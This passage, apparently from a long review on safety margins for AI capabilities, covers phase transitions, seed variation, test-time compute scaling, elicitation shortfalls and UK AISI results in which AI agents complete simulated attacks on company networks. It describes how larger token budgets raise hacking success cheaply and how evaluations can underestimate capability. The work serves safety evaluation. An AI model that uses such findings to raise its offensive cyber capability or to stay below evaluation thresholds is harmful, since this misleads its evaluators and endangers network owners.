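P = 1/(1 + exp(−Nax)),

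where x is the distance from the transition temperature and a describes how strongly each particle favours one phase over the other. This is the same S-shaped curve that forecasters fit to test scores. Its steepest slope is Na/4, which is finite for every N but doubles whenever N doubles. A drop of water contains over 10²¹ molecules, so its curve looks vertical.

If learning works like a phase transition, every capability curve has a Lipschitz constant, but the constant for a small system can't be relied on for a large one. Other changes, which physicists call smooth crossovers, stay gradual at any size. Researchers can't tell a phase transition from a crossover using a steep curve from a single network, so they need to test the analogy on networks of several sizes.

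Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on addition modulo p in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They treated p as the system size and varied the share of possible sums used for training. For each condition, they trained 50 networks and measured how concentrated each network's internal activity was in a few main directions. As p grew, the change from low to high concentration became steeper and settled near a training share of 0.4. The variation between networks also peaked more strongly at larger p, with no sign of levelling off, which counts against a smooth crossover.

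This is good evidence that the analogy holds for one toy task, but Bi and colleagues varied the size of the problem and kept the network fixed. They plotted their results against the share of training data instead of training time, and compared them with only one simple formula for a crossover. In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) varied network size across eight models but studied how bursts in the training updates grow with size, which does not bound the slope of test accuracy.

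The physics of these transitions is unsettled. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) derives a first-order transition for very large two-layer networks, while Bi and colleagues could not determine which kind of transition they had found. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that quantities such as temperature have no established counterpart that can be measured in a training run. To base a safety margin on the phase-transition analogy, a developer would need to know how steepness grows with model size for abilities learned in pretraining, which these experiments do not show.

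### Choosing an internal measure in advance

Suppose an internal measure m changes by at most L per training step, and the developer knows the value m* at which the dangerous ability reaches its threshold. The developer can then apply the safety rule to m instead of the test score, and train for d more steps whenever

m + L·d ≤ m*.

This could work even if the ability jumps at m*. The developer needs a measure it can calculate before the ability appears, a bound on how fast that measure can change, and the value of m*.

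Restricted and excluded loss fail the first requirement. Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network, and networks trained with other settings used different ones, so nobody could have calculated either measure halfway through the run. They also measured how concentrated the weights were in a few frequencies, whichever those were. This measure can be calculated without knowing the final network, but it rose sharply during cleanup, along with test accuracy. Nanda and colleagues say they could not predict when the transition would happen.

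Measures of a model's internals can also jump during training. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) tracks two quantities that describe how a Pythia model's internal state moves from layer to layer. Both changed abruptly between training steps 256 and 512. Howe reports that Hoogland and colleagues detected stages of training retrospectively using another measure, the local learning coefficient, which is roughly how complex a solution the network has settled on.

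Barak and colleagues' measure of weight movement does better, because it was derived from a theory of the task and requires only the current and initial weights. But a language model learns thousands of things at once, and the largest movement of any weight would not show which of them was about to appear.

Other researchers have looked for general warning signs of grokking. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that, on modular arithmetic, a measure of curvature began to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports that a measure of how widely the network's activity is spread over different directions explained about half of the variation in the time left before grokking. On average, the forecast first came within 20% of the true value about 12,000 steps ahead,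 though a forecast that is accurate at one point can later become inaccurate.

Howe's experiments show why such warning signals need stricter tests. One general measure seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but on new runs it also gave warnings for networks that never generalised. Howe then turned to a signal with a known mechanism. An induction head depends on an earlier head that attends to the previous token, so that earlier head should form before the network can copy.

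In 30 small transformers with identical settings, it gave a median of 975 steps of notice, or about 15% of the training time up to that point. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of notice. Howe then applied the forecasting rule, unchanged, to new runs. It was correct for 10 out of 10 with a wider network and less repetitive text, and 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language.

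Howe also tried to break the rule. In a language where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, the alarm went off in all 10 runs that had no way of learning to copy. Requiring a slight improvement in copying as well removed these false alarms. Halving the learning rate (the size of each training update) or the batch size more than doubled the gap between alarm and ability, so forecasting the ability a fixed number of steps after the alarm no longer worked. A proportional forecast worked, because the ability appeared at 1.11 to 1.36 times the training time at which the alarm went off, and five new runs all fell within that range.

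At the median ratio of 1.19, a developer who saved a checkpoint only at each doubling of training time would have about a one-in-four chance of saving one after the alarm but before the ability appeared. To do so reliably, the developer would have to save checkpoints no more than about 11% apart.

Howe notes that for frontier models, nobody knows the precursors of most worrying abilities, developers change their training recipes, and they have no comparison runs in which an ability cannot form. Howe suggests building a library of such runs by removing the training data that an ability needs. For hacking, the developer would first have to work out which data to remove.

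## Identical models trained from different random seeds

A capability curve gives one score for each amount of training compute, but training involves chance, so two runs with the same data, size and settings produce different models. On some tasks, one run succeeds and the other fails completely. A safety margin therefore has to allow for variation between runs as well as for the steepness of the curve.

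### One run per size

A random seed is the number that starts a random-number generator. In pretraining, it determines the network's initial weights and the order in which the network processes its training text.

Scaling plots usually hide the effect of the seed. Most show a single run at each model size, as Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Researchers often use the same seed at every size, but this doesn't remove the effect, because the starting weights that a seed gives a small network have no meaningful relation to those it gives a larger one.

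When researchers use only one seed, it is mainly to save computation. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) cites two recent comparisons of training methods, on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, that ran each method only once. In safety research, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which measures how fine-tuning can make models misbehave in unexpected ways, covers 104 combinations of model and dataset with one seed each, because more seeds would have taken far more computation.

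### Two clusters of scores

Zhao and colleagues used transformers small enough to train hundreds of times. At each size, they trained 250 to count and 200 to add. The counting models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to produce sequences of 60. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers.

At many model sizes, the addition scores fell into a low cluster and a high cluster. A scaling curve jumped when the run at one size fell in the low cluster and the run at the next size fell in the high one, so the curve's shape depended on the seed. On the counting task, one seed produced a sudden jump and another a nearly straight line.

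Across all the addition runs, the average score rose fairly gradually with size, while the most common score jumped. The share of runs that scored above 20% also rose gradually, except that the shallowest networks produced no deep generalisers and successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. The majority of runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a researcher who trained one network per size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

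The average can also fall as networks grow. On the counting task, it fell and then rose as the networks became wider. The successful runs kept improving, but for a while fewer runs succeeded.

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the clusters. Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they rescored each addition answer by the largest loss on any of its tokens. This maximum can't change faster than the fastest-changing token loss, so it doesn't steepen the curve the way multiplying success probabilities does.

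To look for clusters in real language models without paying for hundreds of pretraining runs, they used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training the whole model on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, they did this 80 times for each mixture:

| Share of MMLU questions in the data | Scores of the 80 models on MMLU |
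|---|---|
| 5% | Almost all near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Above 20% | All around 25% or more |

Guessing scores 25%, so a model scoring near zero was failing to give valid answers. The clusters mainly separate models that had relearned the answer format from models that had not, which is less alarming than a difference in knowledge.

For the 10% mixture, the researchers also measured the loss on the answers and applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the observed distribution is from the closest one with a single peak. If the true distribution had only one peak, a distance as large as the one they found would occur less than once in 1,000 experiments. But the models' ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds, so a developer who watched only that loss would not have seen that the models were splitting into two groups.

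The 1.5-billion-parameter model was more consistent. With 10% MMLU data, all its runs scored around chance or better. It also trained for five passes through the data instead of two, so size may not explain the whole difference. With smaller shares of MMLU data, its runs also split into clusters, although the researchers did only 20 runs for each of those mixtures.

A grammar experiment shows that larger networks can also be less consistent across seeds. The networks had to turn statements into questions, and the training examples fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler wrong one. Scores for three-layer networks clustered around 70%, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%, because each had learned one of the two rules. The average over 80 seeds also changed abruptly in this experiment, jumping from near zero to 80% when sentences that favour the correct rule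 reached 10% of the relevant training data.

### Abilities that appear at different times

The seed also affects when a model learns a task. Baherwani and colleagues followed ten Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the prompt contained a string of text followed by the same string without its last token, which the model had to supply. Some of the smaller models never learned this task. All ten models learned it at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, but at different training steps. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

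The researchers found the same general pattern on three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list. They tested each ability mainly with a single prompt, but different prompts for the same task could start to work at different steps.

Averaging over seeds hides these jumps, just as averaging over model families can. A Lipschitz constant estimated from the average would be far too low for any one run.

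Baherwani and colleagues then tested what the models lacked just before the jump. They copied the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) from the first checkpoint with the ability into the last checkpoint without it, leaving the earlier checkpoint's weights unchanged. Copying the patterns of 16 selected heads was enough to produce the ability early and close most of the performance gap. Copying the patterns of fewer heads had a weaker effect.

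The earlier checkpoint therefore already had most of what it needed for the ability, even though it gave the correct token a very low probability. A developer who finds no sign of an ability can't conclude that the model is far from having it. However, the experiment doesn't provide a forecast, because the researchers could identify which patterns to copy only by using a model that already had the ability.

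They suggest that each head searches for useful patterns independently, so that a model with more heads is more likely to find the right one. Taken literally, this would give a limit on steepness. If each of H heads has a chance q of finding the pattern, the model's chance of success is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^H.

For any q, P never rises faster than (ln 2)/e, or about 25 percentage points, per doubling of H. If the ability needs two patterns and the two searches are independent, the limit is about 36 points. A developer could calculate such a limit before training, but nobody has shown that heads in a large model search independently. The limit would also apply only to the chance of success, so an individual model's score could still jump from the lowest value to the highest.

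### The average run and the model that gets built

A Gaussian process can handle variation between seeds by treating it as noise. Che, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL*, do this for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They write the result of one training run with settings x as

y = f(x) + ξ,

where f(x) is the average over all possible runs with those settings and ξ is the luck of this one. SafeOpt's formula for β requires the noise to be sub-Gaussian, which means that for some R and every number λ,

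E[exp(λξ)] ≤ exp(λ²R²/2).

Roughly, large deviations must be no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Fiedler and colleagues note that bounded noise meets this condition. Scores between 0 and 1 therefore meet it with R = ½, even if they form two clusters.

The theorem therefore applies, but it guarantees only that f(x) stays on the safe side of the threshold. When engineers tune a drone, f(x) is the drone's actual performance and the noise is measurement error. With training runs, y is the capability of an actual model, and f(x) is an average that may not match any model's capability.

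For example, suppose that a failed run scores 0% on a hacking test, a successful run scores 80%, and the danger threshold is 50%. The developer considers four sizes of model, each with twice the compute of the last:

| Compute | Chance that a run succeeds | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| 2× | 20% | 16% | 0% |
| 4× | 60% | 48% | 80% |
| 8× | 95% | 76% | 80% |

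The average is below the threshold at the first three sizes, so a perfectly accurate guarantee about the average would certify the fourfold model as safe, even though that model has a 60% chance of being dangerous.

A developer who trains one model at each size has a 30% chance of seeing three zeros in a row, and would then almost certainly see 80% at the fourth size. The developer also has a 15% chance of seeing a model fail after a smaller one has succeeded.

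The plain Lipschitz rule fails when two runs with the same compute get different scores. The distance between them is zero, so if one scores 0% and the other 80%, no Lipschitz constant fits both.

The developer could add an allowance for chance variation between runs. For sub-Gaussian noise, the chance that a run exceeds the average by t or more is at most exp(−t²/2R²). In the example, scores span 80 points, so R is 40 points. Keeping the risk below 5% would take an allowance of 98 points, which is more than the 80 points between failure and success.

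*Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization* (Makarova, Usmanova and colleagues, 2021) describes another approach, which penalises settings with highly variable results. This suits an engineer who wants a reliable machine, but variance is a poor measure of a rare danger. In the example, the standard deviation is 17 points whether 5% or 95% of runs succeed.

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, bound the noise by drawing samples of it and using the largest. Their formula requires 59 samples for 95% confidence that the bound covers at least 95% of outcomes for one measured quantity. They tested the method on synthetic functions and a simulated robot arm, where samples are easy to collect. For an AI developer, each sample would require a complete training run at the model size whose safety is in doubt.

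It might be better to treat the chance that a training run produces a dangerous model as the capability curve, and to set a threshold for that chance. Suppose the developer will accept a 10% chance and knows that it rises by at most 40 percentage points per doubling of compute. Starting from 5%, the developer can certify an eighth of a doubling, or 9% more compute. Establishing the starting value also takes many training runs. If one run produces no dangerous model, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance is below 95%. Showing that it is below 5% at the same confidence takes 59 runs in a row with no dangerous model.

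Small models take little enough compute that a developer can train them many times with different seeds. In the example, 50 runs at the smallest size would have a 92% chance of producing at least one success, and that success would warn the developer long before a typical model had the ability. This works only if the small models have the minimum capacity for the task.

A developer can test a trained model directly, so variation between seeds no longer matters for that model. But the result doesn't carry over to a second run with a new seed, or to a competitor's model trained with the same recipe. If 20 developers each trained the smallest model in the example, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of the models was dangerous.

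### Seed variation in larger models

Most studies of larger models have found little variation. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained most of the Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues used. Of the 50 runs in the collection, only two were outliers in accuracy. Both were runs of the 410-million-parameter model and had sudden spikes in training loss. On individual questions, however, models of the same size agreed only moderately (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so two models with the same total score can have different abilities.

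Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their initial weights. Across 13 benchmarks, the standard deviation between seeds ranged from about 0.2 to 2.2 points. A safety margin can easily allow for this kind of variation. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, an extra 2.3 points of margin would cover 99% of runs.

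But these models had not reached the stage where clusters would be most likely. Training stopped at 210 billion tokens, when they scored only 26% on MMLU. Madaan and colleagues also trained one 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and its MMLU performance jumped at around 800 billion tokens, both in accuracy and on a continuous measure. Because they trained only one such model, they couldn't tell whether other seeds would have jumped at the same point.

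Other results fit the same picture:

- Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that random variation can shift benchmark accuracy by 2–4% in models with 1.3 billion parameters. These models could only guess at the simplest two-step reasoning problems.
- In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with 3 billion parameters had average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5. An average over many tasks could hide clusters on one of them.
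- *MLToolBench* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning three times on an agent with 35 billion parameters, and success rates had a standard deviation of one point or less. All three runs started from the same fine-tuned model, so they shared the luck of its pretraining.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found a way to estimate ordinary seed variation from a single training run. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the initial weights in half of them and the data order in the other half. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these models also fluctuated more between the last checkpoints of a single run. But if a run has settled in the low cluster, a developer can't tell from small fluctuations around that level that a high cluster exists.

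Testing only a few seeds can easily miss a cluster. If 20% of runs succeed, there is about a 50% chance that three runs will all fail, and if only 5% succeed, there is about a 60% chance that ten runs will all fail.

Larger models were more consistent across seeds in the Qwen and Pythia experiments, but this is only partly reassuring because some smaller models had already learned the abilities tested. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were elementary and that all their Pythia models had fewer than a billion parameters. If no model yet has a dangerous ability, the largest model may be the first with any chance of learning it, and developers rarely train a model of that size more than once.

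## Test-time compute: how agents' scores rise when they may spend more

Even when a developer tests a finished model directly, the score depends on elicitation effort. The easiest part of that effort to count is test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses while working on a task, usually measured in tokens. A developer can raise it in small steps, so it should suit safe-set expansion well.

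Researchers have also found that average scores rise with the budget in a very regular way. However, the steepness of an average doesn't limit how steeply the score on a single task can rise, and an attacker may need an agent to succeed at only one task.

### Scores and time horizons

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, describes tests in which agents could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt at a hacking task. Each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so most attackers could afford them.

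AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later analysis, expresses the gain as an 80% time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes with 80% probability. For the best models, the horizon on narrow hacking tasks rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to roughly 14 hours with 50 million. If the horizon grows as a power a of the budget, then

a = ln(14/2) / ln(50/2.5) ≈ 0.65.

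Doubling the tokens therefore multiplies the horizon by 2^0.65, or about 1.6. A developer who set the danger threshold at a horizon of 40 hours and relied on this exponent would certify budgets of up to about 250 million tokens. But 0.65 is an average slope between two budgets, and the curve may be steeper somewhere between them or beyond 50 million tokens.

One reason for the growth is that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each of 289 hacking and software tasks with the time a skilled person would take, and found that tokens rise as a power of that time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If the token limit were the only obstacle, the horizon would then grow at least in proportion to the tokens. But AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's,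 which suggest slower growth, nearer to the measured 0.65. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes the related point that models use more compute partly because they now complete larger tasks.

AISI's technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), covers other subjects. It tested six models with far larger budgets than evaluators normally allow. The table shows the average gain from the top of the normal range to the largest budget tested.

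| Test | Tokens | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

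HealthBench is the clearest exception to the rule that more tokens help. All six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit, and a model answering a medical question has no such check. Users could still get better results from these models than the plateau scores. When McFadyen and colleagues counted a model's best submission instead of its first, the share of HealthBench runs that met a set standard rose by 14 points.

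The effect of spending also varies between security tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with spending. But on a test of defensive investigation, Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score with about a tenth of the tokens the DeepSeek runs used.

### How steep curves average into a smooth one

McFadyen and colleagues built their curves from individual runs. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens that run i needs to solve its task, or infinity if it never does. On a pass-or-fail test, the average score at budget b is

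S(b) = (number of runs with κᵢ ≤ b) / (number of runs).

Each run adds a vertical step at its required budget κᵢ, so the average at budget b is the share of runs that require b or less. The average looks smooth when the required budgets are well spread out. If one of AISI's 71 hacking tasks went from impossible to reliably solved, the average would rise by only 1.4 percentage points.

An agent needs different numbers of tokens on different runs of the same task, so its success rate on that task rises over a range of token budgets. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell et al., ICML 2026) found that this range is narrow. It approximates the success rate on each task as a sigmoid function of the logarithm of the budget, and justifies this with a random-walk model.

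A simple calculation shows why the range might be narrow. Suppose a task takes n steps in sequence, and the tokens needed for each step vary independently with a standard deviation equal to their mean. The standard deviation of the total is then 1/√n times its mean. With 25 steps, about two thirds of runs need a total within 20% of the mean, so raising the token budget by half, from 20% below the mean to 20% above it, lifts the success rate from roughly 16% to 84%. With 100 steps, the same rise takes only a 22% larger budget. If real tasks work like this, the success rate rises most steeply on the longest tasks for a given percentage increase in budget.

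Jorgensen and colleagues contrast this with making several independent attempts in parallel. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds follows the same formula as the independent search by attention heads, so doubling the number of attempts raises it by at most about 25 percentage points. A developer knows this limit before running any tests, but one long attempt has no such limit.

To see what this means for a safety margin, suppose a benchmark's tasks require token budgets spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 100,000 to 1 billion. The average score rises by 7.5 points each time the token budget doubles. One task is dangerous, and its success rate follows a sigmoid with a midpoint of 40 million tokens and a steepness of k = 4 per doubling.

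| Token budget | Average of all tasks | Dangerous task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 50% | 0.03% |
| 20 million | 58% | 1.8% |
| 40 million | 65% | 50% |
| 80 million | 73% | 98% |

A developer who stopped testing at 20 million tokens and assumed that the success rate could rise by at most 7.5 points per doubling would calculate a ceiling of 17% for the dangerous task at 80 million tokens, when the true rate is 98%. The developer would probably have had no warning, because there is a 91% chance that five attempts with 20 million tokens each would all fail.

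The average score can't rise more steeply than the peak density of the tasks' required budgets, however steep the curves for individual tasks are. Its slope therefore depends on how the benchmark's designers spread the difficulty of their tasks, and a different selection of tasks would give the same model a different Lipschitz constant.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeBench*, found the same contrast when they measured working time instead of tokens. They ran five models on 134 long tasks, with three 12-hour runs per model on each task. For every model, the average of the best scores so far closely followed

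S(t) = Sₘₐₓ / (1 + (tₘᵢ / t)^β),

where Sₘₐₓ is the ceiling, tₘᵢ is the time at which the average reaches half the ceiling, and β sets the steepness. The formula explained at least 99.7% of the variation. Single tasks showed long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and irregular setbacks, and the formula fitted better as the researchers averaged over more tasks.

In one task, an agent using GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal. During the fifth hour, it raised its score on one component of the answer from 64 to 89, which added about 7 points to the total score. GPT-5.5's average over all tasks rose by only 2.4 points between the fourth and sixth hours.

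Zhu and colleagues forecast the averages by fitting curves to the first 6.5 hours of the 12-hour run. Their typical error over the remaining hours was less than one point. But the forecast covers less than one doubling of working time and doesn't predict when the score on any particular task will jump.

They also propose a theory. It treats a task as a network of score units, in which units already earned help the agent to earn others. If x is the share earned so far, then

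dx/d(log t) = βx(1 − x),

because progress depends both on what the agent already has and on what remains. The solution is the S-shaped curve above. However, the derivation requires each task to have many small units, or at least that the roughness averages out over many tasks. A break-in that either succeeds or fails has one unit, so its curve remains a step. Zhu and colleagues add that the formula can fail when a task has strong bottlenecks, and an attack that depends on finding one software flaw has exactly that.

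### Newer models have steeper curves

Even for averages, a limit fitted to older models is likely to be too low for newer ones. AISI and Irregular found that older models' scores on hacking tasks levelled off early, while models released from November 2025 could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally improved faster once they began to succeed, except on HealthBench. Most of their advantage came from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably.

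The trend in time horizons also depends on the token budget. AISI had earlier estimated that the frontier horizon doubled every 4.7 months with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. Combining these two figures gives a doubling time of about 2.9 months at the larger budget.

The ratio between the two horizons would then have been 2.4 a year ago, is about 7 now, and would be 20 a year from now. The corresponding exponents are 0.3, 0.65 and 1.0. These numbers are rough, since AISI's two estimates cover different periods, but they show how quickly a limit can go out of date. With an exponent of 1.0, a model with a 14-hour horizon at 50 million tokens would reach 40 hours at 143 million. At 250 million, the budget certified using the older exponent of 0.65, its horizon would be 70 hours.

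This pattern has some theoretical support. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, analysed a simple linear model and found that better training makes the gain from repeated attempts steeper, up to a limit set by the difficulty of the problems.

Older models give even less information about tasks they can't do. Epoch AI notes that more reinforcement learning has let models complete tasks that their predecessors could not complete with any amount of test-time compute. On such a task, the older model scores zero at every budget. Jorgensen and colleagues found it hard to predict which additional tasks a new model would complete. They could distinguish successive generations using only 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens, which helps track progress but doesn't identify which task models will complete next.

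Some evidence suggests that curves flatten at very large budgets. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems and compared them with repeated independent attempts. Any of 11 independent attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the best of ten beats a single other attempt 10 times out of 11. Every tenfold increase in independent attempts therefore adds 400 points on the Elo scale, which converts win rates into ratings. Several agents gained faster than that at first, but by the largest budgets all four were gaining more slowly.

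An Elo rating depends on how often one result beats another, not by how much, so a limit on Elo gains doesn't limit the underlying score. The slowdown may also depend on the tasks. On 17 EdgeBench tasks, one continuous 12-hour run scored 43.0 on average, compared with 36.1 for the best of six separate two-hour runs.

### Elicitation errors mostly run one way

AISI warns that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold that matters for risk. Suppose the danger threshold refers to the most that any user could get out of a model. A test score is then

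y = f − u + noise,

where f is the model's full ability and u is the shortfall from imperfect elicitation. The shortfall can't be negative. SafeOpt's theory assumes that errors average out to zero, and these don't.

Repeating the test reduces the noise but does not change u. After 2,000 attempts with 2 million tokens each, the developer in AISI's example would know the success rate at that budget to within about one percentage point, but the estimate would still be 25 points too low. A Gaussian process fitted to those results would have a narrow interval around a value that is too low.

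The Lipschitz-only method of Fiedler and colleagues can handle one-sided errors because it needs only a limit E on their size, but E would have to cover the largest possible shortfall in a score. AISI found that the latest models scored even higher with budgets above 100 million tokens. It also describes a model that used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress on MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. Newer models gain more from large budgets, so older models' shortfalls are an unreliable basis for setting E.

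AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. This is sensible, but it can't rule out success at a larger budget, because a steep single-task curve also looks flat until just before it rises. How testers collect the data matters too. METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents, points out that an agent may choose a different strategy if it knows its token budget. Its score at the 10-million-token mark of a longer run may therefore be lower than if it had planned for 10 million.

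Extra attempts can also make some scores overstate a model's ability. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) studied programming tests that accept some incorrect programs, so more attempts give a model more chances to pass with a wrong answer. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. This problem matters less for hacking, where an intruder can usually see whether an attack has worked.

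### How far away is a new tool?

The performance of a given model with a fixed number of tokens can vary widely depending on how it uses them. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that models solved 42% of questions when they used 5 million tokens in a single run. When the same total was split across ten runs, at least one run was correct on 61% of questions. A developer therefore has to treat how the tokens are used as another input.

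Developers can count parallel runs, but there is no obvious measure of the distance between a model and the same model with a web browser or fine-tuning on scientific papers. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early way to define one. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores higher when given a tool, and a model without the tool would need training compute C′ to match that score. The tool's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio gives the distance in doublings of training compute.

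For example, Toolformer was a 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, the tools were therefore equivalent to more than 4.3 doublings of training compute. Learning to use them took only about 0.1% of the original training compute. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute.

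The estimates depend heavily on the test. Google's Minerva combined fine-tuning on scientific text with majority voting, in which a model produces many answers and submits the most common one. Davidson and colleagues estimated its gain on four tests:

| Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Distance in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6 | 2.6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 12 | 3.6 |
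| OCWCourses (university problems) | 2,400 | 11.2 |
| MATH (harder mathematics problems) | 1,200,000 | 20.2 |

They considered some of these figures implausibly high and blamed the assumption that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Under that assumption, a gain of g points is equivalent to g/c doublings of compute, where c is the number of points added by each doubling. In another of their examples, an agent method raised a question-answering score by 39 points. A tenfold increase in compute seemed to add 15 points, so they estimated that the method was equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. They estimated the slope from only two models. If scores are still nearly flat, as they may be for an ability that has not yet emerged, c is close to zero and the calculated number of doublings can be enormous.

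The definition is also circular, which limits its use for certification. The distance is defined as whatever puts the improved model on the ordinary capability curve, so a steepness limit that holds for training compute automatically holds for the tool. The uncertainty is then in the distance instead of the slope, and nobody can calculate the distance until someone has built and tested the tool.

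Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, in which developers introduce protections at a lower capability level than the one they currently consider dangerous. Past gains suggest how large this buffer might have to be. In the worked example in the first section, the score could rise by up to 15 points per doubling of compute, and the model had a 30-point margin. A tool with a compute-equivalent gain of 20 could raise the score by as much as 65 points. That exceeds the margin, so a developer who expected users to find such a tool could not have certified even the model it had already tested.

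## The UK's simulated company networks in 2026

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that people or AI agents can attack without harming anyone. AISI has built several that imitate company networks, and the results from them come closest to a capability curve for an ability that developers already treat as dangerous. In April 2026, a model completed one of these ranges for the first time. In December, AISI published results from a much harder range, which one OpenAI model failed to complete on any attempt and its successor completed every time.

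### Steps and completions on The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and AISI divides the attack into 32 steps. AISI reported in April that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and that no model before Claude Mythos Preview had reached the end. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

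| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |

Mythos Preview raised the share of attack steps completed from 50% to 69%, which looks like ordinary progress. The same ten runs also produced the first full completions of the attack that AISI had seen on this range.

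The two measures are connected, because the average rose mainly through the completed runs. Mythos Preview's ten runs averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total. The three complete runs account for 96 of these steps, which leaves about 18 for each of the other seven, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. Mythos Preview's total is 60 steps higher than that of ten average runs by Opus 4.6, and 48 of those 60 came from the three completions. There may have been few runs that ended near 22 steps.

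The average could still have served as a warning. If every step is equally hard, steps fail independently, and a run ends at its first failure, then an average of 16 steps implies a success rate of just over 95% per step and a 22% chance of completing the 32-step attack. An average of 22 steps implies a 46% chance. The actual completion rates were 0% and 30%, so the formula somewhat overestimated the models, which is the safer error. A developer who used it on Opus 4.6 would have expected completions soon, even though there had been none. But the formula could fail badly if one step near the end were much harder than the rest. The average would then stay high while completions stayed at zero, until some model could do that step.

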